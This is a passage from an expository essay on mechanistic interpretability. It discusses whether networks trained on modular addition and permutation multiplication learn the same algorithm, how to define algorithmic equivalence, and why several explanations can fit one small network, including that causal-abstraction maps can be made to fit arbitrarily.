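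This evidence is good support for sine-shaped neurons with a few frequencies, but weaker support for the Chinese Remainder Theorem as a description of what the networks do, because the definition of an approximate coset is very permissive. According to the paper's appendix, every sine-shaped neuron satisfies the theorem linking neurons to approximate cosets. A network that did something quite different with its sine waves after the first layer could therefore still fit much of the description.

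### The same disc in both networks

The approximate theorem allows the Clock and the Pizza to be different ways of doing the same thing. A later paper by largely the same researchers, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim that Zhong and colleagues' normal-attention networks are not Clocks.

They group all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency and study their values before the ReLU. If every neuron in a group is simple, its value can be written as

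cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ)

where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers and φ and ψ are fixed for each neuron. If φ = ψ, this equals

(cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ

The two expressions in brackets are the coordinates of the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the midpoint that the Pizza uses. Every neuron in the group is therefore a mixture of the same two numbers. Over all inputs, the points with these coordinates fill a disc. If φ and ψ vary independently, the group preserves all four coordinates and hence both angles. Two independent angles describe a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

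Their theorem states that, with probability 1, these are the only possibilities if four conditions hold. The neurons must be simple, and the group must contain at least two of them. The values of φ and ψ must come from the same probability distribution, which is plausible because a + b = b + a. That distribution must also be spread over a range of values rather than concentrated on a few.

The assumption of simple neurons excludes the Clock. If F(a, b) is the sum of a function of a and a function of b, then F(0, 0) + F(6, 6) must equal F(0, 6) + F(6, 0). On a 12-hour clock face, cos(w(a + b)) gives 1 + 1 for the first pair and −1 − 1 for the second, so no combination of simple neurons can produce the Clock's angle sum before the ReLU. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks produce it there.

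Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined one group of neurons in each of the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the inputs formed a disc. The neurons in both responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, which had been considered a sign of the Pizza. An MLP that received the sum of the embeddings gave the same result. In an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side, the inputs formed a torus, and four dimensions each accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

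They then trained hundreds of networks of these four types and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. If φ = ψ, the two numbers in this pair should be equal. They were equal or close for most neurons in every type except the MLPs that received the embeddings side by side. The researchers compared the distributions using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero for identical distributions. The distance between networks with constant and normal attention was only 0.02–0.03, compared with about 0.2 between either of them and the side-by-side MLPs. The difference between constant and normal attention was still statistically significant.

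Another test counted holes in the shapes formed by the neurons' values, since a disc has none, a circle has one and a torus has two separate loops. Across 100 random seeds for each type and depth, the first layers of both kinds of transformer mostly formed discs. Later layers formed discs or circles, and the side-by-side MLPs went directly from a torus to a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all four types compute the same map from a torus to a circle, and they regard the disc as only a flattened torus.

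Flattening loses information, however. A network with a torus keeps the pair 1 and 7 separate from the pair 2 and 8, while on the disc both pairs fall on the centre. The disc also doesn't distinguish 8 + 6 from 6 + 8. Both sums have the same answer, but losing the order affects what researchers would find if they tried to change only the first number inside the network.

### What remains of the difference

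The original measures still partly separate the two kinds of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity using every combination of a, b and c, instead of Zhong and colleagues' random sample of 100. They found that networks with normal attention varied widely and that some were indistinguishable from those with constant attention. They concluded that neither measure always distinguishes the two kinds of network and that the distance between the two populations is small.

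The numbers only weakly support the second part of this conclusion. The MMD between the two kinds of transformer was 0.77 for gradient symmetricity, which the paper's own table labels a very strong difference, and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. Two populations can overlap and still differ substantially on average, so even if a measure can't classify every network, that doesn't show that the two kinds are the same.

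The two published models also differ in a way that a shared disc does not explain. After Zhong and colleagues had isolated one circle, Model A failed completely at particular values of a − b, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute differences in the measures to how well a network's frequencies complement one another and how far φ and ψ differ within its neurons. The first cannot explain a result obtained with only one circle, but the second might. Their observation that a few first-layer neurons in networks with normal attention also contained a term that depends on a + b might explain it too. The Clock predicts this kind of term, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret it as attention acting as a weak nonlinear step.

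On present evidence, the account of Model B as a pure Clock is probably wrong about what the MLP receives. The analysis of the published network is better evidence on this point than the population statistics, which come from new networks trained with different settings. A complete explanation would also have to trace how Model B removes the dependence on a − b, from the disc to the logits.

The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem raises a different kind of disagreement, about what "algorithm" means. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* compares the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. Zhong and colleagues could accept this comparison without changing any of their measurements, because they used "algorithm" for the computation on each circle, while the later paper used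 it for the strategy of the whole network. Its appendix assigns the common solution to Marr's computational level, which concerns the problem being solved. Two networks can share a solution at that level and still use different algorithms in Marr's sense.

Later research still uses the original tests. Sager and colleagues trained MLPs on addition with a modulus of 31, using different learning rules. Depending on the rule, the number of neurons effectively taking part ranged from roughly half of the 256 in the first layer to nearly all of them, but distance irrelevance was always above 0.97. They concluded that all the networks used the same periodic computation and that none used the Pizza. This is good evidence against the Pizza, but it does not show that the networks multiply coordinates as the Clock does. The networks received the two numbers side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues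 found that such networks form a torus and also have high distance irrelevance. The test was designed to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, so it can mislead when there is a third possibility.

### Three accounts of multiplying permutations

A similar dispute arose over permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters. Five cards have 120 permutations, and a network that learns to multiply them receives two and must output the single permutation with the same combined effect.

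Bilal Chughtai and colleagues extended the Clock to this task in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). A rotation can be written as a matrix, a small table of numbers, and multiplying two such matrices adds the angles of their rotations. Permutations can also be represented by matrices, so that multiplying two matrices composes their permutations. Sets of these matrices that cannot be broken down into smaller ones are called irreducible representations, and they play the role that frequencies play in modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues claimed that networks turn both permutations into such matrices, multiply them and read off the answer.

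In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the two permutations contributed only a few distinct values to almost every neuron, and that each value corresponded to a coset, which here is a set of permutations that have something in common, such as moving the card in place 5 to place 1.

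In one of their examples, the first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to some place j, which contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to a neuron as j goes from 1 to 5. The second shuffle moves the card from some place i to place 1, which contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 as i goes from 1 to 5. The contributions cancel exactly when i = j, which is when the card from place 5 ends up in place 1. Because a ReLU turns negative totals into zero, the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to tell them apart from a true cancellation. The 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place together identify every permutation of five cards.

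Stander and colleagues presented this as a different algorithm from the one Chughtai and colleagues had described. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both accounts had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors, and each matrix only rearranges them. These vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron for permutations of four objects, and five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions for permutations of five.

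If x and y are the permutations to be multiplied and z is a possible answer, each circuit contributes approximately

−Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′ · ReLU(aᵀ(b − b′))

to the logit of z. The sum runs over all pairs of learned vectors b and b′, a is a fixed vector, and ρ turns a permutation into its matrix. For the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves everything in place, so the matrix changes nothing and each term contains only the product of b and b′. This product is largest when b and b′ are the same vector, but then the ReLU is zero and the term disappears. Because of the minus sign, the right answer avoids the largest deductions. Wu and colleagues prove that it gets the highest score for certain representations.

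This formula explains why both earlier groups found evidence for their accounts. Each neuron belongs to one irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported. It also belongs to a pair of vectors, and the permutations that move one particular vector to another form a coset. To this extent, the two groups described the same neurons in different mathematical terms.

The dispute was partly about terminology, but the neurons' discrete values and the small sets of vectors are facts about the networks, and an account that omits them is incomplete. Wu and colleagues tested how much each explanation captured by using it to prove a minimum accuracy from the weights. With their own explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on permutations of five objects, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The proof did not reach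 95% for the other networks, possibly because the explanation fits them less well or because the method of proof is too loose.

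## When two procedures count as the same algorithm

The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza was partly about how alike two procedures must be to count as the same algorithm. The number of algorithms in a set of programs depends on that standard, so it can't be determined until the standard is settled.

### Five programs and five counts

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* illustrates its idea of an abstract algorithm with breadth-first search. This procedure explores a graph (a set of points joined by links) by visiting the starting point, then all its neighbours, then all their neighbours, and so on. The paper treats it as a template that leaves details open, such as whether the program uses a queue or a linked list.

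Suppose A has links to B and C, B has a further link to D, and C has one to E. The task is to find every point that can be reached from A. At least five programs do this:

- Queue: keep the waiting points in a row of memory cells, take the next one from the front and add its new neighbours at the back. After the visit to A the row holds B and C, then C and D, then D and E.
- Renamed queue: the same program with different variable names.
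- Linked list: store each waiting point together with the address of the next. The list holds the same points in the same order, but the program has to go through the whole list to add a point at the end.
- Layers: replace all the points at one distance from A with all the points at the next distance. The program holds B and C, then D and E.
- Depth-first: follow one path as far as it goes before turning back, which gives the order A, B, D, C, E.

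| Standard of sameness | Programs that count as the same | Number of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | All five | 1 |
| Same abstract template (nearest points first) | All except depth-first | 2 |
| Same intermediate values | Queue, renamed queue and linked list | 3 |
| Same steps at matching cost | Queue and renamed queue | 4 |
| Same program | None | 5 |

Even these standards leave choices that affect the counts. If the template were only "keep a list of waiting points and visit them one at a time", depth-first search would fit it too, and the second count would drop to one. If the linked list also stored the address of its last entry, adding a point would be as fast as in the queue, and the fourth count would drop to three.

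A standard of sameness should be an equivalence relation. Every program must be the same as itself, if P is the same as Q then Q must be the same as P, and if P is the same as Q and Q the same as R, then P must be the same as R. Such a relation sorts programs into separate groups, which one can count. Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* defines an algorithm as one of these groups. A group can be as small as a single program or as large as all programs that perform the same operation. Yanofsky calls the choice of grouping "really a subjective decision".

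### Strong equivalence

Pylyshyn (1980) wanted to know when a computer program explains human thought, so he needed a stricter standard than matching outputs. *Computation and cognition* treats people and computers as physical systems whose behaviour follows rules acting on symbols. Two such systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also produce those outputs by the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations.

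Pylyshyn calls the set of basic operations the functional architecture. These operations are built into the system, so physical laws explain them and they can't be broken down into further steps. Dawson's *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* (2022) cites Pylyshyn's comparison of the architecture to the manual for a programming language. The comparison shows why strong equivalence depends on the architecture. One calculator may have a circuit for multiplication while another adds repeatedly, and nobody can tell whether "multiply" is one step or many without knowing what is built in.

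Dawson lists four kinds of evidence that psychologists use to test such claims. Two of them, relative complexity and errors, came up in the dispute over mental images. The third is evidence of intermediate states, for example from people who talk through a problem as they solve it. The fourth, cognitive penetrability, concerns whether an operation is built into the architecture. If a change in people's beliefs or goals changes how the operation works, it is probably not built in. Someone who knows that two lines are equally long may still see one as longer, which suggests that this part of vision is built in.

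This evidence often fits more than one process. In Saul Sternberg's experiments, people memorised a short list and then judged whether a new item had been on it. Each extra item on the list added about the same amount of time to their responses, and Sternberg inferred that people check the items one by one. But a process that checks all the items at once, and slows down as the list grows, can produce the same steady increase. Dawson's chapter *Cognitive Architectures* uses these experiments as an example of results that support different processes. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* goes further and argues that neither processing times nor verbal reports can help choose between rival programs unless each type of state in a program corresponds to a type of brain state.

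Researchers can look for such states directly in a trained network, and they know exactly which operations the engineers built in. They still have to decide how much of the network counts as one basic operation. If they choose a single multiplication, two networks with different numbers of layers will hardly ever be strongly equivalent. Choosing a whole MLP may make networks count as the same even when their MLPs do quite different things.

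### The case against an all-purpose standard

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of when two programs, perhaps in different languages, express the same algorithm rather than merely compute the same function. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argued that no such definition exists. They considered only algorithms that run without outside input and do a limited amount of work in each step. This restriction doesn't weaken their argument, because a definition that worked for all algorithms would also work for these.

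Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual version divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders. For 44 and 12, dividing 44 by 12 leaves 8, dividing 12 by 8 leaves 4, and 4 divides 8 exactly, so the answer is 4. Euclid subtracted the smaller number from the larger until the two were equal, which takes five subtractions here. A third version uses the distance to the nearest multiple. The multiple of 12 nearest to 44 is 48, which is 4 away, and 4 divides 12, so this version reaches the answer without producing 8.

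Mathematicians call all three "the Euclidean algorithm", although they differ in speed and in their intermediate values. A child who can subtract but not divide could carry out only Euclid's own version. The difference between subtracting and dividing can disappear at a lower level of description. On a very simple computer that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the division and subtraction versions become the same program.

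Blass and colleagues think that whether two procedures count as the same algorithm depends more on purpose than on personal opinion. Suppose one program has to process the output of another. It can store the whole output first, or it can store almost nothing and rerun the other program whenever it needs the next character. For an output of a million characters, rerunning might take about a million times as long. A programmer whose machine has very little memory has to treat these as different algorithms, but one with a small input and a fast machine can ignore the difference.

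Even for one person with one purpose, being the same algorithm may not be an equivalence relation. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion, and then merging the sorted stacks in pairs. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all. Few people would say that slightly larger stacks make a new algorithm, but enough small increases lead from mergesort to insertion sort. If sameness is transitive, the two are one algorithm, which almost nobody believes. Otherwise, programs do not fall into separate groups that can be counted as algorithms.

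The argument shows that no single definition captures everything people mean by "the same algorithm", but people can still stipulate a precise standard for a particular purpose. Blass and colleagues themselves use one called behavioural equivalence, which requires two procedures to have the same possible states, the same starting states and the same rule for moving between states. It counts the subtraction and division versions of Euclid's algorithm as different, and they consider it too strict for many purposes.

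### Comparing models through their possible implementations

Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose a standard designed for neural networks in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They define an interpretation as a simplified algorithm that fits a model at a chosen level of description. Two interpretations are equivalent if they fit exactly the same networks. The running flip and the running product of signs meet this standard if researchers may relabel 0 and 1 as +1 and −1, because each description then fits every network that the other fits.

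Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by sampling. Their procedure, Congruity, doesn't require anyone to interpret either model first:

1. In each model, find components that do not affect its behaviour on the task, and make variants of the model by changing them. The variants should share the model's interpretation.
2. Draw two variants of model 1 and one of model 2. Score 1 if the activations of the first model's two variants are at least as similar as those of a pair from different models, and 0 otherwise.
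3. Do the same with two variants of model 2 and one of model 1.
4. Repeat this n times, add all the scores to get s, and calculate 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the activations don't indicate which model a variant came from, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so s/n is about 1 and the congruity is 1. If variants of the same model are always more alike than variants of different models, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0.

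The congruity can be 1 even when the two sets of variants are easy to tell apart. Suppose the variants of model 1 are nearly identical, while those of model 2 are so scattered that each is closer to model 1's variants than to the other variants of model 2. Step 2 then always scores 1 and step 3 always scores 0, so the congruity is 1. Reporting the two scores separately would avoid this problem.

The measure of similarity is how well a linear formula translates the activations of each network into those of the other:

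d_repr = max( min over A of ‖AH₁ − H₂‖, min over B of ‖H₁ − BH₂‖ )

H₁ and H₂ are the activations, and A and B are tables of numbers that may not magnify what they translate. Sun and Toneva link this to d_interp, the distance between the two sets of implementations. This is the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. They present two bounds as sufficient and necessary conditions for equivalence:

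d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d_repr + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

d_interp ≥ (d_repr − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1)

Each κ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. Δ bounds how far the models' outputs differ, and each δ bounds the error in translating linearly between a model's layers and its output. ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from the activations, and L bounds how much a change in the circuit can alter the activations.

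The upper bound guarantees similar interpretations for similar activations only if the κs are small. The guarantee is weak for an interpretation so abstract that very different networks fit it. The lower bound has a more serious problem, which is that it excludes nothing. A lemma in the paper's appendix shows that, under the same assumptions, d_repr is never more than δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ, so the right-hand side is never above zero, and distances are never negative anyway. Only the experiments, then, support the claim that different activations indicate different interpretations.

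The best of these uses transformers whose algorithms are known. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six solutions in a programming language that translates into transformer weights. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, and two look for duplicates by comparing or counting. Sun and Toneva made 100 networks for each solution, with two to six layers and widely varying widths. Congruity was high between networks with the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting solutions and the other two. The four sorting solutions are therefore closer to one another than to the rest, but the experiment can't determine whether they are one algorithm or four.

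They also tested language models on indirect object identification, the task with Anna, Tom and the bill. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model released in several sizes, and a different one in Pythia, a family of open research models. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies. However, models in one family also share training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

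A third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2, naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next token of ordinary text. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, but no higher for articles and prepositions. Sun and Toneva had expected this, since where a closing bracket goes depends mostly on grammar. They hope such comparisons will let researchers study a hard task through a simpler one.

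### Too loose and too strict

If matching outputs are enough, all networks that solve a task have learned the same algorithm by definition. Sun and Toneva prove that their standard would be equivalent to this one if the level of description could vary freely. Any two models with the same outputs have an identical description at the coarsest level, a single step from input to output. One can also build a third network that runs both models in parallel and averages their answers. Each model's circuit is then a correct simplified description of the third network. A network that computed both the running flip and the counter in parallel would fit both descriptions, but they would still be different algorithms.

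Sun and Toneva therefore fix a level of description for each interpretation. In Congruity, that level depends on which changes the experimenter makes to produce the variants, so the experimenter still chooses the standard in step 1.

A claim that all networks learn one algorithm is informative only if a network could solve the task without using that algorithm. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem template meets this condition, because a network that stored all 3,481 sums for a modulus of 59 in a table would not fit it. The MLPs that learned all 29 frequencies would not fit it either, if the template requires a small number of frequencies.

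The opposite mistake is to require identical weights. The units in a layer of 128 can be listed in more than 10²¹⁵ orders without changing what the network computes. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit, along with its bias, and halving the weights out of it also leaves the computation unchanged. Under this standard, every random seed would produce a new algorithm, and we would learn nothing about training from the variety. Huang and colleagues' comparison of weights showed that correcting for the order of the units is not enough.

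For most purposes, reordering units is like renaming variables. Blass and colleagues point out that even renaming can matter to someone, because variable names as long as *War and Peace* would crash a real compiler.

### Choosing a standard by its predictions

A workable rule is to first choose a set of tests, E, whose results the explanation should predict, such as certain new inputs or certain interventions. Two procedures then count as the same relative to E if they predict the same result on every test in E. This is always an equivalence relation, so it gives a definite count. Adding a test to E can split a group of equivalent procedures but never merge two groups.

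That holds only if the predictions must match exactly. Suppose ten procedures predict accuracies of 90%, 91% and so on up to 99%, and a difference of one point counts as a match. Each procedure then matches its neighbours, but the first doesn't match the last, as with the exam papers. In such cases it is better to report how far apart the procedures are than to count them.

For example, the two interval-timing networks that Turner and colleagues described count as the same algorithm if E contains only the trained intervals, but as different algorithms if E contains longer ones. If E contains patching experiments, pairing and the running flip are different parity algorithms, but the running flip and the multiplication of signs are still the same algorithm.

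Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm or two depends on what a researcher wants to predict. A researcher can treat them as one to predict how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus, but needs to distinguish them to predict which sums fail when only one circle is left. The Pizza then fails on pairs of numbers opposite each other on the circle, while the Clock does not.

Researchers should choose E before they compare networks. Otherwise, they could loosen the standard until the networks count as running the same algorithm. If they don't yet know which predictions they will need, a stricter standard is safer. They can merge two detailed descriptions later, but they can't tell a Clock from a Pizza using a description of only the template the two share.

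## Several explanations that fit one small network

Even a single trained network may have several conflicting descriptions that pass the same test. In that case, passing the test is no reason to believe one description over the others. Méloux and colleagues looked for such conflicts in networks small enough for a computer to check the candidate explanations one by one.

### Two routes to an explanation

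Researchers who find a circuit before interpreting its parts judge the circuit by its error, the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's. They judge the interpretation by its consistency. For example, if they read one neuron as "A", another as "B" and a third as "A or B", the third neuron's activation must fall in the range labelled 1 whenever either of the other two activations does, and in the range labelled 0 otherwise.

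Those who start from a proposed algorithm look for an alignment map, which is a function that translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables. The theory of causal abstraction specifies what this map has to achieve. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and τ is the alignment map. Lᵢ is the network after an intervention i, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and translating the outcome must therefore give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm.

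### One interchange intervention, step by step

Psychologists have tested people and animals on a task called hierarchical equality. Given two pairs of objects, the task is to decide whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) is also the relation within the second. A circle and a square followed by a star and a cross should get a yes, because both pairs differ. One algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables:

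B₁ = 1 if the first two objects are the same, otherwise 0
B₂ = 1 if the last two objects are the same, otherwise 0

It answers yes if B₁ = B₂.

The following network is a simplified version of one that Geiger and colleagues use as an illustration. It receives four numbers, x₁ to x₄, each of which is 0 or 1. Its first layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

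so h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first two numbers are equal and 1 if they differ. The rest of the network computes

y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) + ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

and answers yes if y = 0. Suppose a researcher proposes that h₁ and h₂ together carry B₁, with B₁ = 1 when both are 0.

An interchange intervention tests this by patching the network and the algorithm in parallel. It runs both on a base input, but gives a variable the value it would have on another input, called the source. For example, the base could be 1, 0, 1, 0 and the source 0, 0, 1, 0.

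1. Run the algorithm on the source. The first two numbers are equal, so B₁ = 1.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but set B₁ to 1. Since B₂ is 0, the answer changes from yes to no.
3. Run the network on the source and save h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.
4. Run the network on the base, where the first layer is 1, 0, 1, 0, and overwrite h₁ and h₂ with the saved values. The first layer becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, so y = 1 and the answer changes from yes to no.
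5. Compare the two answers. Both are no, so this pair of inputs counts as a match.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs that match. Sixteen inputs make 256 pairs, and all of them match here, so the IIA is 1.

A wrong proposal gets a lower score. Suppose the researcher proposes that h₁ alone carries B₁. With the same base and the source 0, 1, 1, 0, the algorithm still outputs yes, because the first two numbers differ in both inputs. But h₁ is 0 on this source and h₂ keeps its base value of 0, so the network outputs no. The two outputs match on 168 of the 256 pairs, an IIA of about 66%.

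### All the explanations of an XOR network

Méloux and colleagues trained a small MLP on XOR, the parity of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

For the circuit-first route, a computer ran each possible sub-network without the rest of the network. It found 85 perfect circuits, meaning circuits that made no errors. It then tried to interpret every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, working from the inputs to the output and discarding inconsistent interpretations. The perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

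For the algorithm-first route, Méloux and colleagues chose two formulas for XOR by hand. They then used a computer search to match the formulas' intermediate variables with sets of neurons, and measured the IIA of each match. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings ("minimal" excludes a mapping that is only part of a larger perfect one), including some for each formula, so neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

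Méloux and colleagues describe another XOR network, with 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. In one of its sparsest circuits, a first-layer neuron can be read in two ways. The neuron is most active on the input (0, 0), less active when exactly one input is 1, and least active on (1, 1). A cut-off near 0 separates (1, 1) from the rest, so the neuron is read as computing "not both". A cut-off near 0.32 separates (0, 0) from the rest, so it is read as computing "neither". Each reading fits into a consistent account of the whole circuit. The search allowed only two values per neuron, and a description with three values would cover both readings.

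### How different the explanations are

These totals are lower bounds on the number of descriptions that pass the tests. The interpretation search assigned each gate to a single neuron, so it missed gates that several neurons compute together. In the XOR example with 159 mappings, Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas.

But the totals exaggerate how many different algorithms fit, because some interpretations differ only in a case that never arises. Suppose a neuron receives "not both" from one neuron and "neither" from another. "Neither" cannot be 1 when "not both" is 0, so a gate that copies "not both" and a gate that outputs 1 if either signal is 1 give the same value on every input, yet the search counts them as two interpretations. It lists 24 interpretations for the circuit just described, but only six remain if those that assign every neuron the same value on every input are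 counted as one. An experimenter could in principle distinguish interpretations that match in this way by patching in neuron values from different inputs, which would create the missing case.

The algorithm-first count for the same network has a similar problem. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR and found that four of them had perfect mappings, with twelve mappings in all. One of the four is "A or B, and not both", and another is "not (both or neither)". Their mappings use the same neurons and differ only in which activations they label 0 and which 1, so they are one algorithm by the standard that made the running flip and the multiplication of signs one algorithm. The other two formulas form a similar pair. That leaves two algorithms and six mappings. One algorithm just finds the XOR, while the other also checks that at least one input is 1, which never changes the answer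 on an ordinary input. The network still has more than one explanation, but far fewer than in the raw counts.

### Width, extra tasks and sparsity

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many small MLPs to see how the counts depend on the network. They varied the random seed and the width of the two hidden layers, and left out networks for which they found no explanation.

| Route | Median number of explanations, two neurons per layer | Median number, five neurons per layer |
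|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect minimal mapping. The circuit-first numbers are again lower bounds, here also because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components. Searching every circuit would have taken too long. The number of possible interpretations grows exponentially with a circuit's size, since larger circuits have more neurons to interpret.

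Méloux and colleagues expected that teaching a network of fixed size several logic gates at once would reduce the number of explanations, because a network with more to compute has to use its few neurons more efficiently. The number found by each route fell as they added gates, up to four, and did not change significantly after that. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

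Méloux and colleagues report that neither sparsity (having the fewest parts) nor simplicity singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that a researcher should reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. Much of the ambiguity is in how to interpret a given circuit, which sparsity can't resolve because it only compares circuits. The 24 interpretations described above, for example, are all of the same circuit.

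The same team tested a larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They could enumerate circuits only in its last layers, where they found 3,209 that reproduced the output. Each of these still reproduces the output when combined with the unchanged earlier layers, so the full network has at least 3,209 such circuits. The experiment does not show how many of them differ in an interesting way. Other researchers have since found several circuits for the same task in pretrained language models.

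Méloux and colleagues suggest that using causal abstraction more fully might help, because the theory requires an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. But the alignment map in causal abstraction poses its own problem.

### Maps that mix neurons

The mappings in the small examples assigned each variable to particular neurons. In a trained network, a variable is often spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Geiger and colleagues describe an experiment on hierarchical equality in which researchers could not match B₁ and B₂ with sets of neurons in a trained network. The researchers found a match after rotating the layer's activations, which means describing them by new coordinates, each a weighted sum of the old ones.

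Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the new coordinates can be any function of the old ones, provided that it is reversible. Call this function φ. To swap a variable, an experimenter computes φ for the base and for the source, replaces the coordinates assigned to that variable, and converts the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen coordinates from φ(h_source))

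The network then continues from h′. A method called distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to adjust φ until the network's answers after such swaps match the algorithm's. The network's weights do not change.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ is unrestricted, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task, under five conditions:

- One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
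- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has a separate unit for every variable of the algorithm, in layers that respect the order of the steps, and at least one spare unit in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Some input, or an earlier swap of this kind, must also be able to produce the swapped values. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights meet the second condition with probability 1, if we ignore computer rounding.

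### Why the proof works

The idea is easiest to see in the equality task. We can number its sixteen inputs from 0 to 15 and let φ map the activations for input n to the coordinates (n, n). We then assign the first coordinate to B₁ and leave the second as a spare. The first coordinate determines the input and therefore the value of B₁.

Swapping B₁ as before gives the coordinates (2, 10), because the source 0, 0, 1, 0 is number 2 and the base 1, 0, 1, 0 is number 10. No input produces these coordinates, so φ can pair them with any unused activations. The two numbers identify the source and the base, and therefore determine the algorithm's output, which here is no. The person constructing φ picks unused activations from which the rest of the network also outputs no, and pairs them with (2, 10). Doing the same for all 240 ordered pairs of different numbers gives a map with an IIA of 1.

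The construction uses each condition. If two inputs shared the same activations, the coordinates could not identify the input. If no activations led to "no", there would be nothing to pair with (2, 10). The network has to solve the task because, without a swap, converting a state into the new coordinates and back returns the original state, so the network gives its usual answer. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer to cover longer lists of inputs and algorithms with steps in several layers.

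The network doesn't have to compute B₁, because the map contains a list of the algorithm's answers to every possible swap. A different algorithm would only need a different list. Anderson's proof also relied on an unrestricted translation, but his mimicking theory still had to go through a matching series of states. Here the network's intermediate steps can be quite different from the algorithm's, because the map makes up for the difference.

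Philosophers faced a similar problem decades ago. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation, because one can always pair the object's successive states with the computation's. The usual response was to require that the pairing also preserve causes and effects. The theorem shows that a requirement of this kind is not enough if researchers may choose any alignment map.

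### Perfect scores on untrained language models

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of alignment map. For the simplest, they left the neurons unchanged and searched for the best ones to assign to each variable. Linear maps rotated the activations. Non-linear maps used a reversible neural network, which is more flexible with more or wider layers.

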